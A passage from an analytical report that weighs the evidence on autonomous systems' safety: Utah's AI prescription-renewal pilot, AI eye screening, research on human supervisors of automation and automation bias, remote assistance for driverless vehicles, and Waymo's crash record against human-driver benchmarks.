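But the cases were urgent-care consultations, where a patient arrives with a new complaint and the clinician decides how to treat it, not prescription renewals. In a renewal, a doctor has already chosen the treatment, and the danger is that something has changed since then. Software could be excellent at recognising a sinus infection and still fail to ask about a symptom that makes a blood thinner unsafe.

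The study's other main result also casts doubt on how strict the comparison was. The software's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in only 81% of cases, leaving about 95 mismatches. Only four treatment plans differed, so in at least 91 cases the diagnoses differed but the plans matched. This may be harmless, because many minor infections need the same rest and fluids, but it makes a matching plan weak evidence that the software identified the illness correctly. Experts who reviewed the mismatched diagnoses judged the software's performance superior in 36.1% of them, though that figure alone doesn't show how often the clinician was better.

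A more basic weakness is that high agreement with doctors doesn't show that the software is safe. Suppose 980 of every 1,000 renewal requests are safe and 20 are dangerous. A program that approved everything would agree with a perfect doctor 98% of the time and catch none of the dangerous requests. This is why the IDx-DR trial reported sensitivity separately from specificity. A comparable test for Doctronic would include many renewals that doctors ought to refuse and measure how many the software stopped.

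In the pilot's first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of real cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations, Fierce Healthcare reported. When a reviewer wanted more information, a second doctor looked at the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate 97% of the time. The system passed the other 28% of requests to a doctor, and reviewers thought it had been too cautious in 31% of these.

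The second review could only raise the agreement rate, because it covered only the renewals that the first doctor had objected to. Even so, about 3% of the recommended renewals satisfied neither reviewer. All the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, and the sample was small. The state has since started an independent review.

The disagreements may not have been dangerous. In an early status report, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said that the cases reported so far ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who tried to manipulate the system found possible vulnerabilities, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

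None of this comes close to supporting Doctronic co-founder Adam Oskowitz's claim, quoted by Becker's Hospital Review, that the system is "infinitely safer than a human doctor". Testing that claim would require comparing how often patients come to harm after renewals by the system and by doctors. The American College of Physicians (ACP) objected in June that agreement rates alone do not establish that the tool is safe to use independently. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, told AP that Utah should have demanded data on renewals before the launch.

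Daniel Aaron, a doctor and law professor at the University of Utah, told KUER that flaws in how the pilot now collects data could leave the state with unreliable results and harmed patients. He wants the state to suspend the pilot and redesign it. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, also supports suspension and warns that doctors would review the AI's decisions only occasionally after the first phase.

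The company told AP in July that it expected to move to fully automated renewals soon, but Origo reported in October that doctors were still approving every one. The state has formed a joint working group with the board and removed some drugs from the list, including one for irregular heartbeats. HealthDay reported that Nolla, the company behind the newer acne pilot, met the board before getting approval, and that a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. Utah has since approved another company, August AI, to refill medicines for long-term conditions, though the company will need written permission before it reduces human oversight.

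### Rare harms, new patients and changed software

Even a well-run trial is usually too small to measure rare harms. The IDx-DR trial included 900 people, but only 38 had sight-threatening disease in their photographs. The software missed one of them, and the 95% interval for its sensitivity to such disease was 86.2% to 99.9%. The true miss rate for the most important cases could therefore be anywhere from one in 1,000 to nearly one in seven.

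Larger studies usually rely on existing data. For *The Value of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Screening with the EyeArt System*, Bhaskaranand, Ramachandra and colleagues (2019) ran EyeArt on images from 101,710 past visits to 404 clinics. A sample of this size can include many unusual eyes. But because the photographs already existed, such a study can't show whether staff using the software would take good enough pictures or whether patients would act on the results.

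Trials also tend to produce the least evidence about the patients who are hardest to assess. Of the 73 people who completed the IDx-DR trial but were not included in its main analysis, 48% had a cloudy lens or one that the researchers couldn't grade, compared with 10% of those in the analysis. A clinic with many elderly patients would see more cloudy lenses, and so might get more unreadable photographs than the trial's 4%. New sites can also differ in less visible ways, such as how patiently staff retake a blurred picture.

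Some of the software's errors become harder to see once it is in use. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* notes that autonomous eye screening gives up the continual feedback clinicians would provide. If the software refers a healthy patient, a specialist soon discovers the mistake, but if it clears a patient who has the disease, nobody may look at that eye again for a year. According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, IDx-DR's manufacturer reports that more than 1,000 clinics have used it, but nobody can tell from that use how many cases it missed without a second reading of images from a sample of cleared patients.

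Finally, a trial tests only one version of the software. When the company behind IDx-DR developed a successor, it ran a new study with patients. The successor uses a cheaper handheld camera, takes one picture of each eye instead of two and captures less of the retina. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes the study, which took place in 2023 at eight primary care sites and used endpoints that the researchers set with input from the FDA. They registered the study's plan on 29 March, nearly four weeks after they began enrolling patients, which makes it slightly less certain that they fixed everything in advance.

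Doctronic plans to change its software continually, according to its proposal to the state, by feeding clinical outcomes back into the AI's training and regularly updating its guidelines. The system is due to work without a doctor checking every renewal once it has handled 1,250 patients, but the version in use by then might have handled only a small share of them.

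## Experiments on people who supervise automation

If Doctronic's doctors stop checking each renewal, patients will lose whatever protection those checks gave them. The amount of protection depends on how well people catch a machine's mistakes. Decades of research on this have produced mostly discouraging results, although some arrangements work much better than others.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which is mainly about industrial plants, explains why supervising a machine can be harder than doing its job. Engineers automate a plant partly because they consider its operators unreliable, but they leave those operators every task they couldn't work out how to automate. The operators then mainly watch for faults and take over when one occurs.

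Taking over from an automatic system requires practice. When skilled operators change a setting, they make few adjustments and the plant moves smoothly to its new state, while a beginner overshoots back and forth. An operator who has spent months only watching may have become a beginner again. Operators take over after something has gone wrong, when the job needs the most skill. They also start without a clear idea of what the plant is doing, whereas operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for it.

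Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then someone has to notice if the alarm fails. Automatic controls may also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until they no longer can. If engineers installed a computer because it makes better decisions than a person, the person supervising it is in a poor position to judge them.

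Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for part of each shift, or giving them practice on a simulator, though a simulator can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of. For failures that develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she argued, they shouldn't build the plant. Her paper argued from earlier studies, and later experiments have tested several parts of her argument.

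### Drivers who saw the obstacle and hit it

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, who all worked for Volvo Cars, studied 106 drivers on a test track. The drivers supervised a highly reliable automated car for 30 minutes, and then the car ahead moved out of the lane to reveal a stationary car or a garbage bag.

Reminders from the car kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, and the researchers had told them about the system's limits and their duty to supervise it. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the object, so a camera that checks where drivers are looking would not have flagged them. Victor and colleagues concluded that paying attention includes understanding that you need to act, as well as looking in the right direction.

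With only 76 drivers, the 95% interval for the crash rate runs from about 19% to 39%, and a surprise staged on a track can't show how often drivers would crash on ordinary roads. But these drivers had seen the automation work for only half an hour, and someone whose car has driven perfectly for a year may be even slower to believe that it won't brake.

Other experiments study drivers who may look away until the car signals them to take over. *Model-based estimation of the state of vehicle automation* describes a simulator that gave drivers 45 seconds to take over at the end of an automated stretch of road, but only 8 seconds if something unexpected happened, such as the loss of a sensor. At 70 miles per hour, a car travels about 250 metres in 8 seconds.

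In a 2017 simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, 26 drivers took about 2 to 26 seconds to resume control when there was no emergency. An urgent alarm would probably have made the slowest drivers respond faster. Still, the range matters more than the average, because a car that allows only enough time for a typical driver will hand control to some people before they are ready.

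Drivers can also take back the wheel before they regain full control of the car. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* cites an experiment by Navarro and colleagues in which drivers had to avoid an obstacle. Those who had just taken over from automatic steering strayed further sideways and came closer to colliding than those who had been steering all along. One possible reason is that manual steering links eye movements to hand movements, and automatic steering breaks that link. A study that measures takeover time only until the driver grabs the wheel may therefore underestimate how long a safe takeover takes.

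### Automation bias among radiologists

A radiologist reading a scan usually has more time than a driver, but AI can still mislead them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias.

In that experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale after seeing a rating that they believed came from a new AI product. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

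| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group of radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms for which the AI's suggestion was wrong. These figures don't carry over directly to hospitals, because the AI was fictitious and few hospitals would keep a tool that was wrong in 30% of cases. Radiologists might trust a better tool more and so miss a larger share of its errors, or they might be more careful when a real patient's health is at stake.

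False alarms can mislead readers too. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports on nine readers who checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall), with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in only 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the AI. For moderately experienced readers, the number fell from 18 to 14. For very experienced readers, it was 19 both times, a more encouraging result than the one for mammograms. But each group apparently had only three readers, judging by the number of readings, so one reader who was unusually unwilling to defer to the AI could have made a large difference.

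*Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five professional societies, notes that recent studies question whether doctors and AI software will catch each other's errors. Hospitals often use this argument to justify adding AI. The statement also describes the opposite of automation bias, algorithmic aversion, in which people reject information because it came from an algorithm. The same doctor could show both tendencies, accepting a wrong answer in one case and dismissing a correct one in another.

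There is still little evidence outside a few well-studied tasks. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* labels several biases in breast imaging as theoretical because researchers have extrapolated them from other kinds of work. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the idea that a chatbot's fluent, confident language worsens automation bias as plausible but untested. That possibility matters for prescription software because its reviewers read a written summary and may have no image to check it against.

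### Whether skills fade

The best-known evidence that AI makes doctors less skilled comes from a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues at four colonoscopy centres in Poland. The centres introduced AI that highlights possible growths on the doctor's screen. In the three months before its introduction, experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, the rate was 22.4% in colonoscopies they did without the AI.

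A fall of six percentage points would be serious for patients. But the study was observational and compared patients from two periods, so it can't show that AI caused the fall. In the second period, the patients may have been healthier or the doctors may have been busier.

A later Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted how often the doctors found a growth at least 5 millimetres across:

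| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped inexperienced doctors while they were using it. Neither they nor the experienced doctors did significantly better or worse after it was removed than before it was introduced, but the trial was too small to rule out a meaningful loss of skill. For experienced doctors, the 95% interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. That is nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study, though the two studies counted different kinds of growth.

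The fixed order is another weakness. The inexperienced doctors did their final colonoscopies nearly two years into the study on average, and what they learned in that time could have hidden any loss of skill caused by the AI. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

In both studies, the doctors still guided the instrument and searched the screen themselves, so they got plenty of practice. Someone who supervises an autonomous system gets much less. Bainbridge pointed out that the first supervisors of automated plants had learned the job by running them manually, and that later generations would not have that experience. A study lasting a few months can't test what happens to doctors who never learn to work without AI.

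### When a supervisor makes things worse

The simplest calculation of a reviewer's value counts only the errors they miss and leaves out the correct outputs they replace with wrong ones.

Suppose a system gets 1 case in 1,000 wrong, and its supervisor catches half of those errors but also wrongly overrides 2 correct outputs per 1,000. The 0.5 errors missed and the 2 introduced add up to 2.5 per 1,000, two and a half times as many as the system would make alone.

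In general, let *e* be the system's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the supervisor catches and corrects, and *w* the share of all cases in which the supervisor replaces a correct output with a wrong one. The error rate with supervision is

*e* × (1 − *c*) + *w*

This is lower than *e* only if *c* × *e* is greater than *w*, which means that supervision reduces the number of errors only if more than half of the supervisor's overrides are right. In the example, only one in five is.

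But some errors do more harm than others. If a missed machine error does *k* times as much harm as a wrong override, supervision reduces harm when *k* × *c* × *e* is greater than *w*. In the example, *k* would have to be more than 4. This condition is easy to meet if a wrong override means an unnecessary visit to a specialist and a missed error means blindness, but much harder to meet in a car, where braking unnecessarily and failing to brake can both kill people.

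The condition also becomes harder to meet as the machine improves. If the system errs in 1 case in 10,000 and the supervisor behaves as before, *k* has to be more than 40. And the supervisor probably won't behave as before, because people who rarely see an error tend to stop expecting one.

The Doctronic pilot gives a rough idea of how often real overrides are justified. The first doctor objected to about 9% of the renewals the system recommended, but a second doctor considered about two-thirds of the disputed renewals appropriate. If the second doctor was always right, only about a third of the objections were justified, and the reviews would reduce harm if wrongly approving a renewal is more than twice as bad as wrongly stopping one. That is almost certainly true for blood thinners, which is a good argument for keeping the doctor. But these figures leave out any errors the first doctor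 missed.

Evidence from many tasks is consistent with the formula. In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone found that people working with AI usually did better than people alone, but on average did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Combining the two tended to improve results where people were better than the AI and worsen them where the AI was better. Autonomous systems are most tempting where the AI is better, which is also where a human supervisor is least likely to improve the average result. But an average can hide a few disasters that a person would have prevented, and those may matter most in life-critical work.

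### Remote assistance for driverless vehicles

Most remote assistance staff don't have to watch for rare faults, because they wait for a vehicle to request help. Aurora's driverless lorries, for example, may request help with an unusual road closure. According to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), a lorry that gets no answer should make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Aurora's staff cannot steer, brake or accelerate the lorries.

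Six other companies described their operations to Senator Edward J. Markey in 2026, and five of them also ruled out remote driving. Staff at the sixth, Tesla, can take over a car that is stopped or barely moving and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour, which the company's letter describes as a last resort. The table combines the companies' letters with further answers that Markey's office obtained.

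| Company | Most direct control that staff have | One-way delay | Length of shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Advice only | Not given | 12 hours |
| May Mobility | Advice only | 100–140 milliseconds, 500 at worst | 7¾ hours |
| Motional | Advice only | 300 milliseconds to staff, 80 back | Not given |
| Nuro | Advice only | 200 milliseconds | Not given |
| Tesla | Driving at up to 10 mph | Not given | About 7½ hours of active work |
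| Waymo | Prompting a stopped car to creep at 2 mph | 150 milliseconds in the US, 250 abroad | About 9 hours |
| Zoox | Advice only | 333 milliseconds at worst | Not given |

The senator's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. That makes Tesla's failure to disclose its delays hard to excuse, since its staff are the only ones who can drive the cars. Tesla does say that the car checks connection quality before accepting commands.

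When a company's remote staff only advise its cars, their thinking time matters more than the signal delay. Waymo's letter says that a car waits "a matter of seconds" on average for an answer and keeps driving itself while it waits. In most cases, the car resolves the problem before the answer arrives. But staff can't help if the software fails to recognise a danger and doesn't request help.

Remote assistants can also give wrong advice. Every company said its software would ignore unsafe suggestions, but this safeguard failed when a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus after receiving wrong information. Motional said remote assistance had never contributed to a crash or near miss involving its vehicles. Waymo withheld its answer to the same question as confidential.

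Human Progress, an advocacy site, argued that because 70 Waymo staff can cover 3,000 vehicles, the software must be handling the vast majority of driving situations without help. The staffing figures support only a weaker conclusion, that staff aren't driving the cars remotely. With 70 people on duty at all times, staff work 11,760 hours a week. Waymo gives about 400,000 rides a week, so they have at most 106 seconds per ride, far too little to drive the roughly ten miles the fleet covers for each one. But that is enough time for ten exchanges of ten seconds each on every ride. The true number is probably much lower, since some staff have other duties and a company needs spare capacity for busy periods, but the staffing figures can't show how much lower.

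Waymo keeps its number of requests for remote advice secret. It argues that the number would reveal little about how well its software performs, because the software resolves most requests itself. Waymo could address this by also publishing how often advice changes what a car does. Motional disclosed that the share of its remote interactions involving unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% in 2022 to about 6%. This suggests that its software got better at avoiding such obstacles, but the percentages don't show whether the total number of requests rose or fell.

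An outside firm, TÜV SÜD, audited Waymo's remote assistance programme in 2025 and confirmed that its policies and practices followed an industry standard. The audit covered training and daily operations, which makes it more informative than Waymo's own account. But staff can follow the standard and still give bad advice, and Waymo has not published how often this happens.

Working conditions also vary. May Mobility requires a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes of work, while Aurora's staff work 12-hour day or night shifts with lunch and other breaks. The half-hour limit on watching a quiet display doesn't apply directly to people who answer requests, but a person in the eleventh hour of a night shift may not be at their best when a lorry needs instructions about a blocked road.

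### Designs that make supervision work better

The best evidence for human supervision comes from systems that direct people's attention to the cases most likely to need it. In Sweden's MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary breast screening, where two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening where AI sent most mammograms to one radiologist and the ones it rated riskiest to two. Screening with AI found 29% more cancers, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings.

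This was a large randomised trial with real patients, so it is much stronger evidence than a laboratory study. But a radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial didn't test letting the AI clear patients by itself. The AI also marked suspicious areas on the images, and the trial can't separate the benefit of those marks from the benefit of referring risky cases to a second reader. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that sorting cases this way could have a side effect, because a radiologist whose list contains an unusually high share of cancers may unconsciously change how suspicious a mammogram must look before they call a woman back.

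Asking people to decide for themselves before they see the machine's answer should reduce automation bias. In a 2021 experiment, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos asked 199 people to choose healthier ingredients for meals with an AI's help. Designs that made people think harder, including one that had them decide first, reduced their reliance on wrong suggestions. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most. They were not experts and nothing serious depended on their choices, so the experiment is weak evidence about hospitals.

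Making a decision before seeing the computer's answer also takes time. Bainbridge describes a study in which people performed worse with a computer's help because they still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer as well. A hospital that bought AI to save its doctors' time may not want them to work through every case in full before looking at the software's answer.

Planted errors can keep supervisors alert, and they also measure *c*, the share of errors that supervisors catch. If software errs once in 1,000 cases and a doctor reviews 100 a day, the doctor will see a real error about once every ten working days. Planting one false output a day would reveal the doctor's catch rate within a few months. Airports already use software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags and then notifies the screener that the picture was a test.

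That shows the method is practical on a large scale, but finding a gun in a bag is quite different from noticing that a prescription summary leaves out a symptom. Testers can also plant only the kinds of error they think of. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. Telling people immediately which errors were tests might preserve their trust. A hospital would also have to remove every planted error before it reached a patient.

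The case for giving supervisors enough time and real authority rests on more indirect evidence. Takeover studies show that some people need far longer than others to take over, and Bainbridge thought manual shutdown was workable if the plant could safely be left for several minutes while the operator worked out what was wrong. In the pilot's first phase, Doctronic's reviewers have the authority to hold a renewal, and their objections show that they don't simply approve everything. An employer can weaken such authority without formally removing it. Waymo, for instance, judges its remote staff on handling time as well as correctness, which could encourage them to answer before they have understood the scene.

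Designers can also reverse the roles, so that the person drives and the automation is the backup. de Winter, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, considers people probably inadequate as supervisors of today's driving automation and has investigated cars that work this way. A camera tracks the driver's eyes, and the car takes control only if the driver is distracted. The car gives no sign that the backup is available, so that drivers won't come to rely on it. The F-16's ground-collision system divides the work similarly and has already saved lives, and the pilots stay in practice because they do the flying.

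## Crash records of driverless taxis

Simulations and test drives can only predict how a driverless taxi will behave in service. Waymo's taxis have driven far enough with nobody at the wheel for their crash record to be direct evidence, at least about injuries. But a crash record means little without a human crash rate to compare it with, and the choice of that rate can greatly change the result.

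### Waymo's figures

The latest data on Waymo's safety page run to June 2026 and cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The cars drove about 92 million of those miles in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places, and 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

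The page gives percentages and differences, and the number of crashes follows from them. The intervals below treat the human rate as exact.

| Outcome | Crashes expected at the human rate | Waymo's crashes | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% (85–99%) |

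The 95% figure therefore rests on three crashes. Two more would have lowered it to 91%, so new cases could easily change it. In July 2026, after the period covered by the data, a crash in Los Angeles left a woman critically injured. ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026) cites Waymo's account that another car struck a pedestrian, then swerved into the opposite lane and hit the Waymo.

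The reduction varies a lot by type of crash. At intersections, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles where human drivers would have had 404. In rear-end crashes, they had 88 against an expected 169. The software can do little about a driver who runs into the car while it waits at a red light. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) examined 78 driverless Waymo crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and found that another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind in 48 of them. That review relied on Waymo's own reports.

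### Building the human benchmark

Waymo calculates its benchmark for human drivers from state records of police-reported crashes and official estimates of miles driven. It uses only data from the counties where its taxis operate and excludes freeways and vehicles other than passenger cars.

The human benchmark varies widely by location, from 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco to 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's rate in San Francisco is 0.67, which is 90% below the local benchmark but would be only 66% below the Phoenix one. Waymo also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, a method that *Dynamic benchmarks* describes. Dense districts generally have higher crash rates, so the benchmark rises if the taxis spend most of their time there. The weighting is reasonable because a human driver would face the same streets.

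Waymo doesn't adjust its human crash benchmark for the time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages. People crash more often late at night. If taxis do an unusually large share of their driving then, the benchmark is too low and Waymo's advantage is larger than it appears.

Waymo also raises the human injury rate by nearly half, because federal researchers estimate that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police. Without this correction, the 82% reduction would be about 74%. The 32% estimate is national, and reporting habits may differ in Waymo's cities. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes those comparisons less favorable to its cars.

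The comparison also depends on whether researchers count crashes or vehicles. Police-reported crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, and each driver in a two-car crash has had a crash, so Waymo counts the human-driven vehicles in crashes. Mistakenly dividing the number of human crashes by total human mileage would give a much lower benchmark, and Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would shrink to roughly two-thirds.

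Waymo counts a crash only if something touches its vehicle, to match the way police record crashes. This rule could hide a danger peculiar to driverless cars. In October 2025, a Waymo that had strayed onto a freeway stopped in a traffic lane. According to Understanding AI, an SUV then tried to pass it and hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Nothing touched the Waymo, so the rule would exclude this crash even if it had happened on a city street.

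The human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers and old cars with poor brakes. That suits a comparison with current traffic, but a sober driver in a new car is a tougher standard. There are no public data on how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate in the same way. Insurance records do allow a comparison with newer cars. Waymo cites a study of 25 million miles in which its cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than all human-driven vehicles and 90% fewer than recent models. The small difference suggests that old cars explain little of Waymo's advantage, though the study was not independent, since Waymo worked on it with the insurer Swiss Re.

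### The insurance institute's count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation that American car insurers fund, made its own comparison. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) treated minor crashes differently from Waymo. During the study period, companies had to report even light scrapes to federal regulators, whereas people often don't report them to the police. The researchers read the company's account of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it, disregarding the car's expensive sensors and company branding.

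The study started with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates, incidents on private property and events such as a parking gate hitting a car left 736 crashes. The study classed 159 of these as reportable or possibly reportable, and 64 of the 159 involved a Waymo with no driver.

Waymo's cars had driven about 50 million miles without a driver, so their rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06. Waymo's rate was thus 68% lower, with a 95% interval from 60% to 75%. The cities differed widely:

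| City | Waymo's crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Waymo's difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |

Two crashes in Austin are too few to show whether Waymo crashes more or less often than human drivers, because its true rate could be anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times it. In San Francisco, where Waymo had 25 crashes, the true reduction from the human rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 58%. But the human rate there covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo drove mostly in the city itself.

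The institute's human benchmark for the San Francisco area is about 1.3 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo's human benchmark is about 4.6, even without the correction for unreported crashes. The two benchmarks cover different periods, but most of the gap probably comes from geography, so two defensible ways of drawing the area's boundary can produce human rates that differ by a factor of more than three. The injury crash rate of Waymo's cars in San Francisco was 76% below even the institute's lower benchmark, though they had only five such crashes.

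The comparison also depends on crash severity. In the institute's data, Waymo had 81% fewer injury crashes but only 63% fewer crashes without injury. In June 2025, the company refocused its safety page on the most severe outcomes, according to its release notes (Waymo, 2025). Injuries matter more than vehicle damage, but readers who see only the main page may assume the cars avoid all crashes equally well.

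### What the institute could check for itself

The institute's researchers decided for themselves which crashes to count, and the data on human drivers came from state and federal agencies. But Waymo supplied the mileage and the crash accounts, many of which had passages blacked out. Teoh and Kidd have also worked with Waymo employees to write a checklist for such comparisons. The study is therefore not fully independent, though none of this is evidence of bias.

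The conclusion could hold even if the researchers misjudged many incidents. At the human rate, Waymo would have had 203 crashes over this distance instead of 64. To close that gap, the researchers would have to have wrongly excluded 139 of the 308 driverless Waymo incidents they set aside, and it's hard to believe they got nearly half wrong. They probably did exclude some wrongly. Federal records showed police involvement in 16% of all the crashes they judged not reportable, so their claim that the method was conservative is debatable.

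Company accounts can also influence a reader's judgment of who hit whom in a crash. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to read crash accounts from all the operators. In 26 crashes, the recorded point of contact showed that the automated car hit the other party, but the model's output matched this in only seven. Jang concluded that the model had adopted the operator's framing. This matters because the institute also relied on the accounts when it found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did.

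However, Jang found a similar pattern without relying on the accounts. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front only about 0.12 times as often as they were hit from behind. For human drivers, the ratio is 1. Abrupt braking might distort this ratio by causing cars to be hit more often, but the institute found that Waymo's cars were hit from behind 40% less often than human-driven ones. That result is based on 13 crashes, and its uncertainty interval just includes no difference, so it is only modest evidence that cautious driving doesn't provoke rear-end crashes.

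Waymo's cars also often travel empty, which lowers their injury count regardless of how well they drive. Of the 64 crashes the institute counted, 31 involved a Waymo with nobody inside. Six of those 31 caused an actual or possible injury, compared with 15 of the 33 involving an occupied Waymo. If the empty cars had carried passengers and their crashes had caused injuries at the same rate as those of occupied cars, the 81% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. Across all operators, Jang attributes about 42% of the apparent difference in crash severity between automated and human-driven cars to empty vehicles.

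Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that its cars show a similar reduction in crashes that set off airbags. So empty cars make Waymo's injury figures look better, but they can't account for most of the reduction in injuries.

### What the record shows about deaths

Traffic crashes killed 39,345 people in the United States in 2024, or about 1.2 for every 100 million miles driven. At that rate, Waymo's 271 million miles would result in about three deaths, with roughly a 4% chance of none. Even no deaths over that distance would therefore barely be enough to show that Waymo has a lower death rate than the average driver.

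If the comparison counts vehicles, involvements in fatal crashes are a better unit than deaths, because a two-car crash that kills one person counts as one death but two involvements. Teoh and colleagues found that human drivers had 4,895 involvements in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers covering Waymo's distance would have been in about six fatal crashes.

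Both estimates are rough, because death rates vary so much by place and time. Waymo's researchers have prepared more precise benchmarks for future comparisons. In *High-resolution urban fatal crash rate benchmarks for automated driving system assessment*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues compared the 50 largest American urban areas and found that the rate of involvement in fatal crashes was 7.5 times higher in Memphis than in Boston, and 6.2 times higher on weekend nights than during the day on weekdays.

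Waymo doesn't list fatal crashes separately on its page because, it says, it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison. But its category for serious injuries includes deaths, so its cars were in at most three fatal crashes in the five cities through June 2026, not counting any crash for which Waymo is still waiting for a police report. The institute found no fatal crashes of driverless cars in the federal data through 2024.

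With six fatal crashes expected, the strength of the evidence depends on how many of the three crashes were fatal. If none were, an average driver would have about a one in 400 chance of such a good record. If all three were, the chance would be about one in seven, and the record would be weak evidence of any improvement.

A man has since died in a crash involving a Waymo in Dallas, which is not among the five cities. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reported that, according to police, a car hit the man in August and he then struck a Waymo in the opposite lane. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so it would count a crash like this if it happened in one of the five cities. With so few deaths, one crash that no driver could have prevented can change the result considerably.

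There are other reasons to expect fewer deaths. Alcohol can't impair the software, and Waymo designs it to obey speed limits. In simulations of real fatal crashes, it avoided most of the collisions. Waymo also says its cars address the danger of unbelted passengers, but the evidence for this is less convincing. In the institute's data, five of the 33 occupied Waymos carried someone who wasn't wearing a seat belt.

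### Other operators

No other operator has a public record comparable to Waymo's. Companies must report crashes to American regulators but don't have to report how far they drive, and Waymo's competitors publish little or no mileage. The institute counted 141 crashes for Cruise, General Motors' former driverless-taxi company, and 53 for Amazon's Zoox, including those under supervision, but it couldn't calculate a crash rate for either company.

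An earlier study, *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), used mileage that companies had reported to California regulators. It found that Waymo's driverless cars in San Francisco crashed less often per mile than human ride-hailing drivers, while Cruise's crashed significantly more often. The distances were short, at about a million miles for Waymo and three-quarters of a million for Cruise. Still, two companies with the same kind of permit in the same city had opposite results, so Waymo's record doesn't show that other companies' cars are safe. Cruise stopped driverless operation in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian.

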